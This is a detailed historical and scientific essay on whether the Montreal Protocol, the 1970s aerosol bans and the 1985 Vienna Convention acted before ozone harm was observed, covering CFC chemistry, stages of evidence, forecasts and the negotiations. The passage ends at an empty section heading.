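# Did the Montreal Protocol Act Before Ozone Harm Was Observed?

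## How CFCs destroy ozone and what counts as observed harm

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are very stable industrial gases, and some related chemicals. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, described it to the US Senate as "preventive action on a global scale". Some people who warn about artificial intelligence now cite it as a precedent for acting on a theory before anyone has seen harm. But British scientists had reported the ozone hole, the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring, in May 1985, more than two years before the signing. Whether governments acted before harm depends on what counts as harm, and the chemistry allows several answers.

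### What the ozone layer does

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at around 50. If all the ozone in the atmosphere sank to the ground as pure gas, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, the United Nations Environment Programme's guide to ozone.

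That small amount absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, ultraviolet radiation with wavelengths between 280 and 315 nanometres. UV-B can damage DNA. When more of it gets through, it raises people's risk of skin cancer and cataracts, weakens their immune systems, and harms crops and aquatic life.

Sunlight constantly makes new ozone. Ultraviolet radiation splits an O₂ molecule into two oxygen atoms, and each atom joins another O₂ to make O₃. Other reactions turn ozone back into ordinary oxygen. The amount of ozone overhead depends on the balance between the two processes, so a gas that speeds up the destruction thins the layer even if production stays the same.

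### The hypothesis of Molina and Rowland

Chemists first made CFCs in 1928, as coolants for refrigerators. The gases are not toxic, do not burn and react with almost nothing, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, car air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents for electronics. Demand grew by 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975, according to *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006), a review by one of the two chemists who first saw the danger to ozone.

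In 1972, F. Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, learned that the British scientist James Lovelock had detected CFC-11 (CCl₃F) wherever he looked for it, including in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. Its concentration was only 40 to 70 parts per trillion, but that accounted for roughly all the CFC-11 that industry had ever made, so hardly any seemed to have left the atmosphere. Rowland and Mario Molina, who joined the Irvine group in 1973, set out to determine where it would end up.

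Gases ordinarily leave the lower atmosphere in one of three ways. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, which lasts about an hour. Rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride within a few months. Hydroxyl (HO), a short-lived and highly reactive molecule, oxidises most gases that contain carbon–hydrogen bonds. None of these processes removes CFCs, because they are transparent to visible light, barely dissolve in water, and contain no hydrogen for hydroxyl to remove. So they stay in the air and mix slowly upward.

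At around 30 kilometres, with more than 98 per cent of the atmosphere below it, a CFC molecule meets ultraviolet radiation of very short wavelength, which oxygen and ozone keep from reaching lower altitudes. This radiation breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

CFCs take a long time to reach the stratosphere and break up. Molina and Rowland calculated average lifetimes of 40 to 60 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12, the two common types. Later measurements gave lifetimes of 45 and 100 years, each within the calculated range.

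The free chlorine atom will almost certainly react with ozone, which at that height is about a thousand times likelier than a reaction with methane. Two reactions then follow each other:

(1) Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

(2) ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

In reaction (1), a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In reaction (2), the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, producing O₂ and freeing the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule. Because the chlorine is not used up, it is a catalyst, and the two reactions form a catalytic cycle. Reaction (2) also removes an oxygen atom that would otherwise have formed new ozone.

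The chlorine atom eventually reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. On average, the atom has destroyed about 1,000 ozone molecules by then. But hydroxyl reacts with hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere and frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone. This cycle ends when the air sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes the chlorine. Rowland estimates that one chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before this happens, while UNEP says "many thousands". On either figure, a gas present in parts per billion is enough to thin the whole layer.

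Molina and Rowland published the hypothesis in 1974. They projected 1972 emission rates into the middle of the twenty-first century, calculated that the world would eventually lose 10 per cent or more of its ozone, and recommended a worldwide ban. They made this calculation before anyone had measured a chlorine compound in the stratosphere.

The calculation also implied that ozone loss would build up gradually and be strongest at altitudes of about 35 to 40 kilometres. The ozone hole instead opened within weeks each spring, mostly between 14 and 22 kilometres, where single oxygen atoms are so scarce that reaction (2) hardly runs. UNEP attributes most polar ozone loss to two other cycles, which begin when chlorine monoxide reacts with itself or with bromine monoxide. CFCs were the source of the chlorine for both kinds of loss, but scientists looking at the Antarctic data in 1985 could not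 determine the cause from the 1974 equations and had to investigate further.

### The delay between production and ozone loss

The state of the ozone layer in any year reflects CFCs made long before. In *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, Mégie (2006) estimates an average of ten years between the production of a CFC and its effect on ozone. This includes the time before the gas escapes into the air and the time it takes to rise. Spray cans release the gas at once and refrigerators after several years, while rigid insulation foam holds it in closed cells and may not release it for decades. Once released, the gas takes three to five years on average to rise to the stratosphere. (Rowland gives five to seven years for it to mix fully into the stratosphere.)

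He also writes that the ozone trends scientists observed in the mid-1980s reflected only CFC emissions from before 1970, less than a quarter of everything emitted by then. His own ten-year average would put the cutoff at about 1975, but the difference is smaller than it looks. If production grows by 10 per cent a year, everything more than ten years old makes up about 39 per cent of the total ever produced, and everything more than fifteen years old about 24 per cent. Real growth slowed after the mid-1970s, so these shares are rough and probably somewhat low. Most of the CFC molecules that had already reached the stratosphere were still intact, because their lifetimes are 45 to 100 years.

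So the ozone loss observed in 1985 was a fraction of what existing CFCs were going to cause. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that if anyone observed an effect on ozone, it would keep getting worse for some time, whatever governments did next. Consistent with that warning, Mégie estimates that chlorine in the stratosphere did not peak until around 2000, although factories had almost stopped making CFCs by 1995–1997.

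Waiting also lengthened the recovery. Mégie calculates that the stratosphere could remove about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs a year while its chlorine stayed below two parts per billion, the level at which large polar ozone losses began. In 1987 industry was making a million tonnes a year, and each further year at that rate added about five years to the recovery. A government that waited for visible ozone loss before acting would be unable to prevent a good deal more of it.

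### Six stages of evidence

A long way separates a calculation about chlorine from a patient with skin cancer. Scientists covered it in steps, with different instruments and years apart:

1. **Theory.** CFCs ought to destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland, 1974.
2. **CFCs and chlorine in the stratosphere.** In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect air and found CFC-11 thinning out with height just as the calculations had predicted.
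3. **Ozone loss observed.** The ozone hole in May 1985; smaller losses over the populated northern latitudes in March 1988.
4. **Loss attributed.** Chlorine from CFCs caused the ozone hole. The decisive measurements date from expeditions in 1986 and 1987.
5. **More UV-B measured.** Instruments at the surface pick up the extra radiation.
6. **Damage to living things measured.** Extra radiation has injured people, animals or plants.

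"Harm" can mean that ozone has been lost, that CFCs are known to have caused the loss, that more UV-B is reaching the ground, or that the extra UV-B has damaged living things.

Even what counts as observed ozone loss is not clear-cut. In a 1982 report, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that ozone had already declined at 35 to 40 kilometres, where the chemistry described in 1974 should have been most effective. But the total amount of ozone overhead, which governs how much UV-B comes through, showed no decline. This was an observed loss three years before the ozone hole was reported, but it would be hard to call it harm.

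The evidence on UV-B is even less clear. In 1988, the same year scientists established the northern losses, another group reported that ground-level UV-B in the United States had been falling. People cited that finding for a decade. Much of the trouble came from the instruments, which combined all UV-B wavelengths into one reading and had calibration records too incomplete for measuring long-term trends. Rowland considers that measurements published in 1993 settled the matter, because they recorded ozone and UV-B together and found that one rose as the other fell. A decade later, Mégie still saw no observational proof that UV-B had increased outside the polar regions, because cloud, haze and the height of the sun also affect how much reaches the ground. The two positions are probably compatible. The 1993 work linked UV-B to ozone, but showing a lasting rise at a typical non-polar site would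 have required decades of well-calibrated readings, which did not exist.

Injury to living things takes the longest to appear. The most common skin cancers come from exposure to ultraviolet light that adds up over a lifetime, so any cases due to thinner ozone would appear many years after the ozone loss, among a much larger number that would have occurred anyway. If "harm" means only this kind of injury, almost any ozone decision of the period can be described as coming before harm was observed.

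Sources differ on whether "harm" means the damage to the ozone layer or the effects of that damage on the ground. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which preceded the protocol, governments undertook to protect health and the environment against "adverse effects" of activities that modify the ozone layer. Under this wording, the change in the layer is the cause, and the harm is what follows on the ground. Mégie, however, calls the ozone hole itself an ecological disaster. Both usages are reasonable, but a writer who proves that no one had measured extra UV-B cannot conclude from this that no one had seen anything wrong.

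When governments signed the protocol, the ozone hole had been public knowledge for 28 months, so they acted after harm was observed if ozone loss counts as harm. They acted before it was observed if harm means extra UV-B at the ground. Benedick points out that nobody had found a rise in UV-B by then and that the available readings suggested a decrease.

The main dates below come from the timeline of NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, with additions from Rowland and Benedick.

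- 1974: the Molina–Rowland hypothesis
- 1975: CFC measurements in the stratosphere
- 1977: World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer
- Late 1970s: aerosol bans in the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway
- 1982: US report of ozone loss at 35 to 40 kilometres
- March 1985: Vienna Convention
- May 1985: first report of the ozone hole
- August–September 1987: aircraft measurements over Antarctica
- 16 September 1987: Montreal Protocol
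- March 1988: report of the Ozone Trends Panel
- 1990: London amendment
- 1992: Copenhagen amendment

### Which came first, and what caused what

A list like this can show whether a finding came before or after a decision. Determining whether the finding influenced the decision requires evidence of what the decision-makers knew, how they interpreted the finding, and what they would have done without it.

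A discovery cannot have caused an earlier decision, so the ozone hole played no part in the aerosol bans of the 1970s. Even if a discovery came first, it may not have affected the decision. Governments may have reached the same agreement anyway, or the negotiators may have set the news aside because they did not know how to interpret it.

Benedick's testimony makes claims about both sequence and cause, which need separate checking. His claim that thirty years of measurements had revealed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes is about sequence, and the scientific record can confirm or refute it. His claim that the treaty was not a response to harmful events is about cause. He does not deny that the delegates knew of the ozone hole, but he says most scientists at the time considered it an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had a natural origin.

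Mégie considers 1987 the moment of greatest scientific uncertainty in the whole affair because researchers could not yet explain the ozone hole quantitatively. That uncertainty did not mean an absence of harm. When governments signed the Protocol that September, ozone over Antarctica was clearly disappearing, although the cause had not been proved. Mégie thinks no definitive answer is possible on whether strict controls would have come about without the ozone hole, but he adds that the sceptics had not been persuaded before it appeared.

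## The aerosol bans of the 1970s

A decade before the Montreal Protocol, several governments restricted CFCs, starting with spray cans, although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. In the mid-1970s, propellants for deodorant, hairspray and similar products accounted for more than half of the CFCs that Americans used, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule in the Federal Register (1993).

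### The boycott

Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC sprays in September 1974, three months after publishing their hypothesis. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for an immediate ban. Its evidence included a Harvard forecast that ozone would fall by 10 per cent within 15 years at the current rate of use, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) noted. The commission refused in July 1975 because it considered the evidence insufficient, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

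Shoppers and manufacturers moved faster. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues trace the steps in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*. In February 1975, viewers of the television comedy *All in the Family* heard that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer "and kill us all". In June, S. C. Johnson, a large maker of sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed a ban that would take effect in 1977. Three more companies followed in July. By August, firms that sold CFC-free sprays were running advertisements against CFCs, and New York State had required a warning label.

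American sprays released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). Emissions therefore fell 41 per cent before the federal ban took effect. Andersen and his co-authors credit the boycott, and the timing is consistent with that. Shoppers who refused to buy CFC sprays and companies that expected a ban or wanted a cheaper propellant probably all contributed, but the totals don't show how much each mattered.

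### The American ban, 1976 to 1979

Some accounts, including Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, date the federal ban to 1976, and others to 1978. The official documents that settle the date are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) final rule, in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), and the announcements by the CPSC and the EPA.

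- October 1976: the FDA and EPA announce that they intend to phase out CFC sprays
- April 1977: the FDA orders warning labels
- 13 May 1977: the agencies publish the proposed ban
- 17 March 1978: the final rule
- 15 October 1978: chemical companies must stop making CFCs for most sprays
- 15 December 1978: manufacturers must stop filling cans with them
- 15 April 1979: companies may no longer ship the cans between states, though shops may sell what they have

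Federal law did not yet ban CFC aerosols in 1976. That December, the head of the EPA was still describing plans to draft regulations (Train, 1976, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). The government decided on a ban in March 1978, and it began to apply to companies seven months later.

A federal task force had looked at the problem in 1975. In a report issued by the Federal Council for Science and Technology and the Council on Environmental Quality, it concluded that restrictions seemed necessary unless new evidence appeared. But it left the decision until the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had reported.

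In September 1976, the Academy estimated that if companies kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, the world would eventually lose between 2 and 20 per cent of its ozone, with a best estimate of about 7 per cent. Ozone would fall by 0.1 per cent a year at first, and by a total of 3.5 per cent after 50 years. The Academy calculated that past releases had already removed about 0.5 per cent. *Aerosol Sprays*, an article published in the magazine *Resources* at the time, explained that nobody could have detected this loss because natural fluctuations could change ozone by 5 per cent in either direction.

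The Academy thought that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but that a delay of up to two years would do little damage. It calculated that if CFC use were halved in 1979 instead of 1977, the difference in ozone loss would never exceed one-sixth of 1 per cent. The delay would cause perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later. New measurements made during the delay would reduce the uncertainty.

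Governments drew opposite conclusions from this report. The American agencies announced their plans within about a month. The British minister Denis Howell told Parliament that the Academy wanted more research before anyone decided whether to regulate, and that this was close to Britain's position (Hansard, 1976).

The American agencies departed less from the Academy's advice than it might seem, because they in effect used the recommended two-year delay to write their rules. Train argued that they had to begin at once if they wanted final rules within that time. The FDA later pointed out that its first deadline, in October 1978, fell after the two years ended. It also promised to suspend or withdraw the ban if new research removed the reason for it.

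Several companies still wanted more time, arguing in part that no measurement had shown ozone declining. The American Chemical Society objected that no earlier regulation had rested on an unverified scientific projection, and called doing so "a very dangerous precedent". The FDA conceded that the experimental tests were incomplete but replied that the law did not require it to wait for actual injury. It added that the best available estimates pointed to an unacceptable loss of ozone and that nobody could say when scientists would resolve the remaining questions.

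This exchange, in the Reagan Library folder, is one of the most direct statements in the ozone record of acting before harm was observed. Both sides agreed that nobody had observed a loss, and the FDA went ahead anyway. Its evidence went beyond the equations of 1974, because balloons had found CFCs in the stratosphere in 1975 and scientists had tested several other parts of the models. The United States acted at the second of the six stages of evidence.

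### Why spray cans came first

Senior officials openly defended the ban as a precaution. Russell Peterson, who chaired the president's advisory Council on Environmental Quality, had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, a CFC manufacturer. Morris quotes his argument that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty". Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, called the decision "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk".

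Schmidt's argument depends on both of its halves, and the first was easy to defend for spray cans. Antiperspirants, deodorants and hair products produced more than half of the world's CFC releases, while home refrigeration produced less than 1 per cent. People who wanted these spray products could buy a roll-on or a pump bottle instead.

CFCs had advantages as propellants. They kept the pressure in the can steady, produced a very fine spray, had no smell and did not burn. Hydrocarbons were cheaper and could do most of the same things, but they were highly flammable, and compressed gases lost pressure as the can emptied. *Resources* counted giving up CFCs as a loss of convenience and possibly of safety.

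The ban affected between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans that Americans bought each year. In the CPSC's May 1977 announcement, the EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. At the favourable end of both ranges, the savings would have exceeded the losses even if CFCs had turned out to be harmless.

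The exemptions show how much the other half of Schmidt's comparison mattered. The agencies let companies keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, a mine safety device and some insect sprays. They also left out refrigerators, air conditioners and other non-propellant uses, which together accounted for about 40 per cent of American emissions, and planned to propose rules for them in 1978. The theory applied equally to all these uses, since a chlorine atom from a refrigerator destroys as much ozone as one from a can of hairspray, but they were harder to give up.

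### Canada, the Nordic countries and the European Community

Sweden and the United States both have a claim to the first national ban. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) dates the Swedish ban to 23 January 1978, while Andersen and colleagues date it to December 1977. Either way, Sweden decided before the American final rule of March 1978, but its ban took effect only on 30 June 1979, after all three American deadlines had passed.

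Canada had relied on voluntary cuts and was still preparing regulations in October 1978. It later restricted the sprays by law, as did Norway. Andersen and his co-authors also list a ban in the Netherlands, but in October 1978 the EPA mentioned only a labelling requirement there.

These were small markets. The United States made about 40 per cent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 and Western Europe about 37 per cent, so a serious cut in world production depended on the European Community. In December 1977 the aerosol manufacturers' associations of West Germany and Switzerland agreed to reduce their use of CFCs by 30 per cent from the 1976 level by 1979. The Community's governments adopted a decision on CFCs on 26 March 1980 and undertook to review it within months, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980). Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019),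 citing an article by Benedick, reports that the decision also called for a 30 per cent cut from the 1976 level in the use of CFCs in sprays.

The EPA estimated in the Federal Register that the American ban, by comparison, cut CFC use in sprays by about 95 per cent and the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half. This probably gives the ban too much credit, since much of the decline came before it took effect. Even so, the United States had almost eliminated CFC use in sprays, while the Community was making only small cuts.

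### The forecasts rise and fall

Forecasts of ozone loss got worse while the agencies were writing their rules. In 1977 modelling groups working with NASA expected an eventual loss of 10.8 to 16.5 per cent, and the FDA cited this as a further reason to act. In 1979 the Academy raised its forecast to 16.5 per cent, with half of the loss expected within the next 30 years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, gives the Academy's 1976 figure as 7.5 per cent, slightly more than the "about 7" that others quoted.

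By 1981 the standard calculation of ozone loss had fallen to perhaps 6 per cent, according to Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) was subtitled "Estimates Halved". By 1984 the Academy had concluded that total ozone might even increase, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

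Most of these changes came from laboratories, where chemists were measuring again how fast certain reactions run. One of them mattered especially in 1977:

HO₂ + NO → HO + NO₂

The reaction turned out to be much faster than anyone had assumed. It produces hydroxyl (HO), which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the models now had more active chlorine and predicted more ozone loss. After 1979, new measurements showed that reactions with nitric acid and other compounds remove hydroxyl faster than expected. With less hydroxyl below 30 kilometres, less of the chlorine there was in a form that attacks ozone, and the forecast loss shrank.

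In a December 1977 update, the Academy noted that major upheavals had dominated recent work on stratospheric chemistry, but it thought further ones were becoming less likely. Between 1976 and 1981, the forecast of ozone loss more than doubled and then fell by more than half.

The predicted ozone loss in the upper stratosphere hardly changed as the calculations were revised. Cicerone saw "no serious doubt at all" that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at around 40 kilometres, and field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis. The uncertainty was about the total amount of ozone overhead. As ozone thinned at the top, more ultraviolet light would get through and make new ozone below about 25 kilometres, and in some versions of the calculation this nearly made up for the loss. CFCs could therefore harm the ozone layer even if total ozone changed little or not at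 all, though it would have been easy to read such a forecast as meaning they were harmless. The models also lacked the polar chemistry that causes the ozone hole, a weakness that nobody yet knew about.

### How the momentum faded

The American government had meant to go further. In April 1980 an EPA official told an international meeting in Oslo that the United States would cap its CFC production, and described the cap as neither the first step nor the last (EPA, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). The cap never became a binding rule, and neither did the controls on refrigerants and other uses that the agencies had promised in 1977. Molina and the environmental lawyer Alan Miller testified to the Senate in 1981, and Miller warned that waiting ten years would be expensive.

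The falling forecasts may have contributed to Washington's decision to drop the ceiling, which it had announced when the Academy's estimate was at its highest and abandoned as the estimate came down. But a new administration that was hostile to regulation also took office in January 1981, and the remaining uses were harder to replace. Higher forecasts also didn't always lead to stricter rules. The Community settled for its 30 per cent cut in 1980, when the Academy was forecasting a loss of 16.5 per cent, whereas the American agencies had announced a near-total ban on a forecast of 7 per cent. A British government report of the time considered all such estimates to be of doubtful significance, and a government that didn't trust the models had little reason to respond when their results got worse.

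World use of CFCs grew by about 10 per cent a year until 1974, then fell by about 15 per cent in 1975. The whole decrease was in the United States. American factories made 737 million pounds of CFCs that year (about 334,000 tonnes). If the country's 40 per cent share of the two main gases held for all CFCs, world production was roughly 840,000 tonnes. Mégie puts world production at 800,000 tonnes in 1978 and a million in 1987.

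Emissions stayed flat until 1984, according to Andersen and colleagues. Sprays used less and less CFC, but producers made up for the lost sales by promoting other uses, such as CFC-113 for electronics. From 1985 to 1987 emissions climbed quickly again. The boycott and the bans had prevented growth for about ten years, which mattered a good deal because production would have doubled in a little over seven years at the old rate. But even flat emissions far exceeded what the stratosphere could remove, so chlorine kept accumulating throughout.

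### What stronger early action might have achieved

Several researchers have since modelled policies that governments did not adopt. In Mégie's scenario, an international agreement halves CFC production for all uses in 1978, from 800,000 to 400,000 tonnes a year. In the mid-1980s, satellites and other instruments confirm that ozone at altitudes between 35 and 45 kilometres has declined by 5 per cent, and governments halve production again, to 200,000 tonnes. That is about the yearly limit for keeping chlorine below the polar threshold of two parts per billion.

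In this scenario, chlorine reaches about 2 parts per billion in 1988 instead of 1980 and settles at about 1.9 in the early 1990s. In reality, it rose to 3.8 by 1995. Mégie concludes that the two cuts would have prevented the ozone hole.

The extra cost of acting early would have been modest. He estimates that the actual replacement of CFCs and related gases costs about $256 billion worldwide from 1975 to 2075, in 1997 dollars. This uses a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, which gives later costs less weight. By his estimate, early action would have cost about 13 per cent more at that rate and about 3 per cent more at 2 per cent.

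The gap narrows because early action costs more at first and saves money later. It adds about $2 billion a year for two decades, or $40 billion in total. After 2010 it saves about $1 billion a year, because industry never has to give up CFCs completely and can keep their most valuable uses. Those savings reach $65 billion by 2075, so early action is cheaper if future costs and savings are not discounted. These figures do not include the value of avoiding the ozone hole.

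The chlorine figures are less certain than the costs. Mégie gives 1.2 parts per billion for 1978 and says that chlorine first reached 2 in 1980. That is a rise of 0.8 in two years, but chlorine rose by only 1.8 over the next fifteen, so one of the early figures is probably wrong. If chlorine was already close to 2 in 1978, halving production that year may have been too late to keep it below the threshold, and a final level of 1.9 leaves almost no margin.

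The scenario also relies on knowledge that nobody had. Scientists learned from the ozone hole that two parts per billion was critical. Mégie acknowledges that if the world had stayed below that threshold, they would not have discovered how important polar chemistry was, and sceptics would have been harder to persuade of the second cut. Governments would have had to halve production again because of a loss high in the stratosphere that barely affected total ozone. He accepts that, given the information available at the time, either taking or declining the early path could have been rational.

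Willi and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, consider earlier action. They suppose that the whole world stops relying on CFCs and similar gases immediately after the warnings of 1974 and 1975 (the second concerned CFCs as greenhouse gases), using only substitutes and technology that already existed. They find less ozone depletion worldwide, an earlier recovery, less warming and a smaller ozone hole. Mégie, by contrast, expects no hole at all, even though he assumes slower action. Restricting the model to existing technology makes it fairer to the people of the time, but those people would still have had to agree worldwide, within months, to give up refrigerants and solvents because of a new hypothesis. They would also have had to know in advance which substitutes would work well enough in every use.

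Other studies compare the real world with a modeled one in which CFCs are not controlled. They include Prather and colleagues (1996), Morgenstern and colleagues (2008) and Newman and colleagues (2009), and together they find severe global ozone depletion by the middle of the twenty-first century. Morris says this literature explores the benefits of the boycott and the national bans as well as those of the treaty. Newman and colleagues calculate that, without controls, nearly two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065, and sunlight in a city like Washington would have burned skin in five minutes. The EPA estimates that the treaty as later strengthened will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States among people born between 1890 and 2100. Andersen and colleagues cite both Newman's calculations and the EPA's estimates.

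These numbers are the best measure of what was at stake, but they are a poor guide to what a reasonable official should have expected in 1976. The Academy's estimate of 7 per cent assumed constant releases and was made without knowledge of polar chemistry. The later models include that chemistry and typically assume that production grew by around 3 per cent a year for decades. They also assume that people would have kept making more CFCs as they watched the ozone layer disappear. Some government would surely have acted before 2065, so the models overstate what any single decision prevented, including the aerosol bans.

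The United States and a few other countries banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s, before anyone had observed ozone loss. The bans removed a convenience that had cheaper substitutes. All the models of early action depend on extending the limits to refrigeration, foams and solvents, which no international agreement did until 1987, when the ozone hole was already public knowledge.

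## The Vienna Convention of March 1985

While forecasts of ozone loss rose and fell, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) was trying to get governments to act together. Its 1977 World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer was a programme of research and monitoring. In May 1977, UNEP's Governing Council set up a Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to assess the science. In April 1980 the Council recommended that governments significantly reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and stop adding capacity to make them, but it could not oblige them to. In May 1981 it decided to prepare a framework convention, a treaty that commits states to cooperate and sets up later talks but imposes no limits itself.

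The drafting took seven meetings, from January 1982 to January 1985. Experts from 50 states attended at least one, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the first draft and later proposed an annex that would limit CFCs. The experts agreed on most of the convention, but they moved the limits into a separate draft protocol and could not agree on it.

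### The Toronto Group and the European Community

The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, known as the Toronto Group, wanted to start with spray cans. Under their final proposal, each state would choose one of four measures:

- cut the CFCs it used in aerosols by 80 per cent from their peak within four years
- ban all but essential aerosol uses within four years
- cut aerosol use by 70 per cent within four years and freeze its capacity to produce CFCs
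- cut its total use of CFCs by 20 per cent from the peak within four years

The European Community proposed that all states build no new capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 and, within two years, cut their use in aerosols to 30 per cent below the 1976 level.

The Commission of the European Communities, in *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), called the Toronto Group's plan "a multi-option to disaster" and argued that it targeted the wrong uses. Between 1976 and 1983, the main producers' sales of the two gases for aerosols had fallen from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes a year, but their sales for all other uses had grown from 318,000 to 433,000 tonnes. If those other uses grew by only 3 per cent a year, total output would reach 1.8 million tonnes before 2030, nearly three times the 1983 figure, even if aerosol use did not rise. An aerosol ban would delay this by a few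 years.

At the working group's last session in January 1985, a month before the Commission set out this case, the American expert had objected that the Community's ceiling was too high to matter. The expert warned that the damage could be irreparable before production reached the limit, and that countries would then have to give up uses that were harder to replace than hairspray. The Commission's own figures supported part of this objection, because European factories were running at about 65 per cent of capacity and might not reach the limit until 2000. The American expert also argued that freezing capacity would lock in existing market shares and so disadvantage developing countries.

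Each side was largely right about the other's plan. Each also proposed rules that it already had. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted aerosols in the 1970s, while the Community had already capped its capacity and adopted the 30 per cent cut. Central College notes, following Benedick, that neither side's protocol would have required new controls at home.

The deadlock persisted despite new science. In November 1984, Prather and two colleagues published calculations in *Nature* suggesting that ozone might fall steeply, not gradually, once chlorine passed a critical level. People called this the "chlorine catastrophe". The American expert took it as a reason to cut emissions at once, while the Community's expert thought it supported a cap, because the Co-ordinating Committee expected little change in total ozone for decades unless production grew several-fold, which a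 cap would prevent. A European chemical industry association also presented model results in support of a cap.

Neither plan would have been enough, though nobody in 1985 knew how much of the two gases the stratosphere could remove each year without large polar ozone losses. The Commission thought world capacity could safely rise to about a million tonnes a year, five times Mégie's later estimate of that limit. Ending aerosol use everywhere would still have left the main producers selling 433,000 tonnes, more than twice the limit.

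In January 1985 the working group gave up trying to choose and sent both versions to the diplomatic conference in Vienna.

### What the convention required

The conference ran from 18 to 22 March 1985. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) lists 36 participating states, along with observers from seven other states and from associations representing the chemical and aerosol industries. Delegates adopted the convention on the last day.

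The convention's preamble refers to the "potentially harmful impact" of changes in the ozone layer. Article 2 obliges states to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment against adverse effects "resulting or likely to result" from human activities that modify or are likely to modify the layer. By including the word "likely", governments accepted in principle that they could act before anyone had proved damage.

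The specific duties were much lighter. States agreed to cooperate in research on the chemistry of the ozone layer and on how changes in it would affect health, living things and climate. They would monitor the layer, exchange scientific, technical and commercial information, and report what they had done to regular conferences. They also agreed to adopt laws or policies to restrict activities "should it be found" that these had, or were likely to have, adverse effects. But they had to do so only as far as their means and capabilities allowed, and the convention set no limit on producing or using CFCs.

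### The resolution that set the 1987 target

The conference also passed a resolution on CFCs, which mattered more for later events than the convention itself. The United States and its allies introduced it at the last moment, according to Central College's summary of Benedick. European industry opposed it, and many governments were unenthusiastic. Three European Community members (Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands) helped it pass, as did Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, who gathered support among developing countries.

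The resolution acknowledged that the working group had failed to finish a protocol, and asked Tolba to reconvene the negotiators. They were to work on short-term and long-term strategies "to control equitably global production, emissions and use of CFCs". Before that, governments would sponsor a workshop to reach a common understanding of likely future emissions and of the costs and effects of different controls. Tolba could then call a diplomatic conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". Meanwhile, the resolution urged states to control their own emissions as far as practicable.

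None of this was legally binding, and some governments were openly reluctant. Japan declared that any decision on whether to continue work on a protocol should wait for the Co-ordinating Committee's results, and that each country should decide for itself how to control emissions (UNEP, *Declarations made at the time of adoption of the Final Act*, 1985). Spain stated that the appeal for interim controls was addressed only to individual countries, not to regional organisations acting for them.

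Still, the process largely followed the resolution. UNEP reported that experts from 26 countries attended the second part of the workshop. They included experts from India, which had not been in Vienna, and from China, which had been there only as an observer. Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, and governments signed the protocol in September 1987.

The resolution is the strongest evidence that work on the Montreal Protocol began before the ozone hole was public knowledge. By 22 March 1985 governments had a draft protocol, a mandate to finish it and a target year, so the discovery of the hole, published in May, cannot have caused any of these.

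### Who knew about the Antarctic losses

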